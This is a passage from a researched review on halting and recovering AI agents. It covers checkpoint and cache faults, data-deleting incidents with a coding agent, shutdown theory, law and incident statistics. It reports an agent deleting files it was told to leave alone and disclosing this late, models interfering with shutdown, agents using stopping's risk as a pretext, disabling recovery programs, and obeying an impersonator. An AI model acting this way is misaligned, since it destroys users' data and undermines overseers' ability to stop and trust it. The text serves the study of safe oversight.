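| The checkpoint left something out | The agent remembers approving a file that has since reverted to a template | 1,166 (67%) |
| Saved parts come from different moments | The agent remembers that tests passed, but the files predate the repair | 489 (28%) |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 198 (11%) |
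| Repeated steps turn out differently | A random test misses a fault that it found the first time | 1,174 (68%) |
| An outside effect has no record | The agent creates a second access key, and the first stays active | 40 (2%) |

Capturing more state helps with the first two problems. E2B saves all the files and memory of the agent's isolated computer, and it had neither problem in any run. But repeated steps still came out differently in 175 of its 347 runs. In Cline, a coding agent that lets users restore files and task history separately, the saved parts came from different moments in 249 runs.

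Wu and colleagues counted a run when the mismatch involved something that could change the task's result, whether or not it did, so the percentages measure opportunities for harm. The figure for outside effects is low because most of the tasks used local files or simulated environments. An agent that pays invoices all day would encounter this problem far more often.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether changing the order of steps would prevent unrecorded effects. An agent can pay an invoice and then save a checkpoint, or save the checkpoint first. In 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to computing resources, they caused a failure between the two steps and then resumed the agent. It repeated or skipped the action in 90 cases when it acted first, and in 93 when it saved first. They always caused the failure at the worst moment, so these figures cannot be used to predict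 how often agents will pay twice. Reordering alone does not remove the danger, and they recommend request numbers, joint transactions or a lasting record of each effect.

The model can also keep traces of work the user has rejected. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it does not have to process the same text again. An application may delete a rejected plan from the conversation while the model keeps the cache built from it.

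In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested seven freely available models on a task that involved sending a sensitive document to an approved recipient. After the application deleted a rejected plan that named someone else, each model received identical text with either the old cache or a newly built one. The document went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the new one.

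| Model | Wrong recipient with the old cache, out of 9 cases |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Phi-4 and Seed-OSS-36B | 0 each |

The result holds only for applications that keep a session's cache after a rollback. Some serving programs, including vLLM, reuse a cache only for text that is still in the request, so they do not have this fault. Zhang and Yang could not inspect commercial providers' caches. The 63 cases covered every combination of seven models, three sources for the rejected text and three strengths of wording, so 25 out of 63 is not an estimate of how often real decisions change.

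Ordinary logs may not reveal such a fault, because the rejected text is missing from the request. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) built a log that also records what moves between an agent's prompt, memory, files and cache. They tested it on 240 runs, half of which contained deliberate faults. A log of tool calls caught 16.7 per cent of the faults, a standard activity log 23.3 per cent, and their own log 98.3 per cent. They designed their log for faults of this type, so its score on unfamiliar faults could be lower.

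### Two clean-ups that deleted live data

In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using the coding agent Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, says the agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources. The command deleted the system that ran the course platform.

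An automated cleanup that should only have removed duplicates erased a live system. Fortune (2026) traced the cause to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that 2.5 years of records disappeared, along with the backups. Claude had advised against letting two sites share infrastructure. Grigorev later recovered the database. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he took responsibility and argued that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

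The deleted snapshots show why a backup needs to be out of the agent's reach. They would have protected the database against many faults, but the clean-up could delete them too, much as one flood reached all of Arkema's backups.

The second case involved a developer who had asked Claude Code to repair some software in a test copy and leave the working files alone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that the agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten earlier tasks had gone well. The final task was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted the files they led to.

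An AI agent deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The developer's version history did not help recover the rest, because the agent had also deleted the stored contents of the files. The agent reported the mistake only after it had finished.

At about 500 deletions a second, someone who stopped the agent within ten seconds would still have lost about 5,000 files. A safer clean-up would rename the test folder, check that the live files still opened, and delete the renamed folder later without following links. This account is weaker evidence than Grigorev's because it rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

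### What each kind of evidence can show

In experiments, researchers know how many attempts were made as well as how many failed, and they can compare the system's state before and after. They can also change one thing at a time, as Zhang and Yang did with the cache. But researchers choose the tasks and usually the faults. A benchmark of local files will contain few payments, and a designer who has not thought of folders that link to live files will not test for them.

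Field reports reveal such faults, the size of the losses, and what people do under pressure, such as choosing "allow always" to get past a stuck installation. The reports cannot show whether one product is safer than another, because nobody counts the recoveries that went smoothly. A dramatic deletion is also more likely to reach the news than a duplicate address.

Trofimov and Novikov's study falls between the two, because its agents made their own mistakes in a setting where the researchers could inspect every database. In four of the 30 harmful recoveries, the agent deleted something it should have kept, as happened in both clean-ups. This suggests the incidents in the news were not just freak accidents, though the study did not measure how often such deletions happen in live systems.

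None of these studies specified a safe state for a task, halted the agent at different points and measured whether the task reached that state in time. A company that runs agents could collect this evidence by recording the task's state at every halt and the state it reached afterwards. The company would need about 300 halts in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 fail. The database migration has five points at which a halt calls for a different response, so testing each one to that standard would take about 1,500 halts.

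## Who may stop an AI system and who carries out the shutdown, from 2016

A tested shutdown is useful only if someone has the authority to order it and something can carry it out. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, and the machine then stops automatically. In a chemical plant, a worker who notices a leak may first have to persuade a qualified operator to start a shutdown sequence that takes several minutes.

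### Stopping at once or stopping in order

An emergency stop should override everything else a machine is doing. This matters especially for an AI agent, because the agent itself may be what has gone wrong. But an orderly shutdown takes time and further action. In the database migration described earlier, if someone halts the process during the switch, a program has to let customers save changes again within 30 seconds.

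An agent that is allowed to keep running until it judges the task safe can cite the danger of stopping as a reason to continue. Its warning that stopping now would lose records may be true, but it may also be a pretext or a mistake, since an agent that has misjudged its task can also misjudge the danger of stopping. The operator seldom has time to check.

The conflict is partly about words. A category 1 stop on a factory machine overrides every other function, yet it uses the motors to brake before it cuts the power. The operator's command takes priority immediately, although the machine needs a few seconds to stop. An agent's designers can do the same by deciding in advance what a stop triggers at each stage of the task, which actions it allows and how long they may take, so that nobody has to weigh the agent's reasons during the emergency.

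The system also has to show the operator that an orderly stop has begun. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people stop dangerous machines, describes the passenger alarms on British trains. The alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations the train keeps going and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, noticed little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 climbed out onto the track. An operator who presses stop and sees an agent still sending commands may likewise assume the stop has failed and cut the power during the clean-up.

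### Three ways to carry out the shutdown

The agent can wind down its own work, a simpler program can do it from a prepared plan, or a person can take over. Suppose an abrupt halt would cost a company £10,000 in repairs and lost sales, and an agent that has gone wrong could do £1 million of damage while winding down. The chances of failure below are invented, except the one for a person, which matches the Health and Safety Executive's assumption about operators.

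| Who makes the task safe | What can go wrong | Expected cost per stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The abrupt halt always does its damage | £10,000 |
| The agent, at a planned maintenance stop | One agent in 10,000 has gone wrong | £100 |
| The agent, after a suspicious action | One agent in 10 has gone wrong | £100,000 |
| A separate program | It fails one time in 50, with the same result as an abrupt halt | £200 |
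| A person | They fail one time in 10, with the same result | £1,000 |

With these figures, cutting the agent off is better than letting it wind down if the chance that it has gone wrong is above 1 per cent. The reason for the stop should therefore determine whether the agent takes part in the shutdown.

The agent can be useful for winding down its own task because it has the most information about it, such as what it has promised a supplier. To do this, it must keep some of its permissions and report honestly. It must also be running, so it cannot help during an outage at the model's provider. In controlled tests, some models have also interfered with a shutdown to finish their work. If the agent does wind down its own task, a program outside its control should enforce the time limit and the list of permitted actions.

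A separate recovery program works like the verified backup controllers that engineers have used since the 1990s. It needs a plan for the current stage, its own credentials and a correct reading of the state of the task. It fails if the plan is out of date or if nobody wrote one, which is likely when the agent accepts any instruction. It can also be tampered with. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers, which they discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit its own recovery program could disable it in the same way.

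A person can deal with a situation nobody planned for, but needs time, access and an understanding of the process. People also get worse at monitoring a system when they rarely have to intervene. Even trained people with clear rules often do not act. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots abandoned only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to go around.

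Someone who does act may not know what the stopped machine depends on. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and opened the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. This made the locomotive safe from the fire but left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had not applied enough hand brakes to hold the train alone. As the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The new rules that followed covered how to secure a stopped train.

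A separate program and a person work better together than either does alone. The program can bring the task to an intermediate safe state within seconds, which gives the person time to read the record and decide what to do with the rest of the task.

### Who may order a stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, which the table summarises.

| Kind of stop | Example | Who may start it | Main difficulty |
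|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | People fail to press the button, or press it without cause |
| Sequenced | Process plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | An abrupt stop can cause the accident |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers respond | Stopping one train affects the others |
| Distributed | AI agent | Several companies, each for its own part | Nobody can stop the whole, and the agent may work around a stop |

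Even a simple stop button can fail to prevent harm if nobody presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers walked by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that people need to know they are allowed to stop the machine.

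Open access also leads to false alarms. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

An AI agent may also stop for someone who has no right to give the order. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to power off, erase its files and hand over administrator rights. Perez concludes that an agent's controls must verify who sends a stop command and whether that person has the authority to send it. But verification can block the person closest to the danger. In his example, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. He therefore proposes that physical equipment have a manual control that anyone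 present can use.

The two proposals are compatible if the stop can only move the task to its prepared safe state. A false alarm then causes some delay, and a company can let many people use the stop. Deleting files, transferring rights and restarting the agent are separate actions that should require proof of identity.

A stop order also has to reach the right company. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent.

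| Where the halt acts | Who usually controls it | What can continue or remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | Someone, or an automatic process, may start the program elsewhere |
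| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program, with its tool calls under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Actions already taken in other systems |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The same, and the logs may be damaged |

Even together, these halts would not reverse a payment or withdraw a message. Perez finds no law in force that covers the last three, and none that coordinates a halt at several of them.

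### Interruptible learners and abortable plans

Stopping a learning agent can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, aims to prevent this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California announced the work in June 2016 in a notice titled *New paper*. At the time, Orseau worked at Google DeepMind and Armstrong was a research associate of MIRI.

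In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers consider the outdoor job more important. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do so for the same reason.

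Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the robot learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. When a stop signal arrives, a separate set of rules, the interruption policy, takes over the robot's actions. The chance that the robot takes any particular action is:

θ × I × (chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (chance under its normal policy)

I can be anywhere from 0, when the situation does not call for an interruption, to 1, when it does. θ limits how often a stop signal takes effect.

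Whether interruptions bias what an agent learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if an interruption forces a different one. Forced actions therefore do not bias its estimates in the long run. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions do bias it, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change fixes this.

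The proof comes at a price that matters for an emergency stop. The agent has to keep exploring, so θ must start below 1 and only approach it over time. One schedule that satisfies the proof is:

θ = 1 − 1 / √n

Here n is the number of times the agent has been in that state. On the hundredth visit, θ is 0.9, so the agent ignores one stop signal in ten. On the ten-thousandth, it ignores one in a hundred. At every step the agent decides again at random whether to obey, so holding the button down will usually stop it soon. But a physical emergency stop should not depend on a rule like this, because a robot at the edge of a cliff may fall if it ignores the signal for even one step.

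The theory also leaves the choice of safe state to the designer. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that the interruption policy might make a robot step away from a cliff or stop all motion. Their proof holds for any interruption policy, including one that freezes the robot in a dangerous place.

In the short encyclopedia entry *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that paints a car pink by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button would stop the AI, but the machines might carry on. Under an abortable plan, the AI would build the machines so that an abort command makes them all destroy themselves, with very little further action by the AI.

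A plan made up only of reversible steps prepares for clean-up in advance, as when an agency books only hotel rooms that it can cancel. This is a good rule for the early stages of a task. Applied to a whole task, it would forbid anything irreversible, so an agent could draft an announcement to a thousand customers but not send it. The abort command also has to keep working for as long as the effects could spread.

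### The cost of not caring about shutdown

Another way to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown is to make it indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this sacrifices too much performance.

Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays the end. The agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, while an indifferent agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the indifferent one would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score because it compares each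 run only with the best possible run of the same length.

Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and he suggests reading their method as a deliberate compromise between performance and safe shutdown. The case for accepting that compromise rests on a theorem by Elliott Thornley, one of Cullen's co-authors. Under certain assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. On this view, losing some coins is acceptable because the method removes the agent's motive to resist shutdown.

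Thorstad answers that a request to shut down gives the agent information. His dog would rather keep whatever it has picked up in the street, but drops it when he asks. An agent that cares what people want may also treat an urgent request as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous, so it would prefer to stop once asked. He accepts that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want, but does not think this means they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

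He is probably right that full indifference is impractical for everyday agents. His argument is a weaker basis for an emergency stop, because people need one most when the agent's judgement or its concern for their wishes has already failed.

Indifference would not make a shutdown safe either. In the earlier case of a robot that has left a pan of oil on a lit hob, the agent controlling it can stop now, or run for ten more seconds and turn off the hob. The second run is longer, so an agent with preferences only between runs of equal length would not prefer it to stopping now.

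### What the law says about a safe halt

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most direct attempt to make a safe state a legal requirement for AI. Article 14(4)(e) requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk uses include hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, so the rule probably doesn't cover many office and coding agents.

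The Act originally scheduled this article to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The article does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. IEC 61511, by comparison, requires designers to document the safe state of each safety function. The AI Act requires the provider to build in a way to stop the system and requires the company using the system to assign people to oversee it, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to carry out the shutdown.

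California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, the model itself and every version of it under their control. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure", but the bill did not specify what they should do first or how an agent's unfinished work should reach a safe state.

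The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require a developer to be able to take four measures: stop the model from running, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a serious incident, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its operating records. The bill also takes account of the risk to critical infrastructure, but it does not put the measures in order.

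Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Three of the seven provide for halting a system in operation. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again. The survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so a driverless car may face stricter rules than these results suggest.

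Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 covers interruption most extensively of the four AI companies' policies that Perez compares. Developers must make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. They must also describe how they would roll the system back or turn features off, and how long that would take. But the standard is written as if a way to stop the system already exists, and does not require anyone to build one.

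None of this specifies what the model itself should do. A company could add a rule that its models must accept shutdown even if a task is unfinished. The agent could then no longer use the unfinished task as a reason to carry on, but the rule would not reverse the effects of the unfinished work. For example, a model could obey the rule and leave a customer with a hotel booking and no flight. The rule is safe only if another program or person is ready to clean up.

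Shutting down an AI system usually takes more than one company. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing AI agents, including interruptibility. The resulting report concluded that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use the agents.

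### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also examined a public database of reported AI harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and he resolved their disagreements under rules he had mostly set in advance. He then excluded cases in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system.

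| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or institution responsible | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. But for systems that acted with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A new legal power to stop such systems would not be enough, because someone would also have to build the means to use it.

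The 80 per cent figure is not the failure rate of stop buttons, because the database collects harms, and a stop that prevented one is less likely to appear in it. Many entries concern deepfakes and other false content. Under Perez's rules, these count as gaps in the law, which raises the legal share. Some harms were over before anyone could react. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as an incident without a stop, although only a system that recognised the lorry in time would have helped.

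The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The study did not measure whether the 241 systems that did stop ended up in a safe state, so it cannot show how often an abrupt stop made matters worse.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

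On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

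The government cited a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter that blocked the method, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

An agent that depended on either model would have lost access to it at whatever step it had reached. The American order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 was better designed for this problem, because it took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. A similar rule for AI models would refuse new tasks at once and give running agents a short time to reach a safe state, using only the actions in their shutdown plans. Users cannot count on this extra time, because allowing it would not be acceptable if the model itself were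 the danger. They therefore need a recovery program that works without the model. The database migration described earlier would meet this requirement, because separate programs do the copying and the switching.

A company also needs a way to work until the model returns. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 600 patient messages a day, and its staff can read 200. After 19 days without the model, 7,600 messages would be waiting. The staff would need another way to find the urgent ones, such as a form on which patients describe their symptoms. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service of this kind, and reports that neither existing business continuity rules nor the AI laws require it.

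Another model can serve as a backup only if the same order does not remove it. A company that used Mythos 5 with Fable 5 in reserve would have lost both together, as Arkema lost its generators and its nitrogen to one flood. A model from another provider would have remained available under this order, but the company would have to test it on the task beforehand, including on taking over another model's unfinished work.

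Returning a model to service also needs a plan. After 19 days, card holds have expired, colleagues may have finished some tasks by hand, and a new filter may block a step the model used to perform. An agent that simply resumes could repeat a payment or overwrite newer data, so it should first check the state of each task. Each 737 MAX had to receive the required corrections before it could fly again. Perez finds no AI law that specifies who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence.
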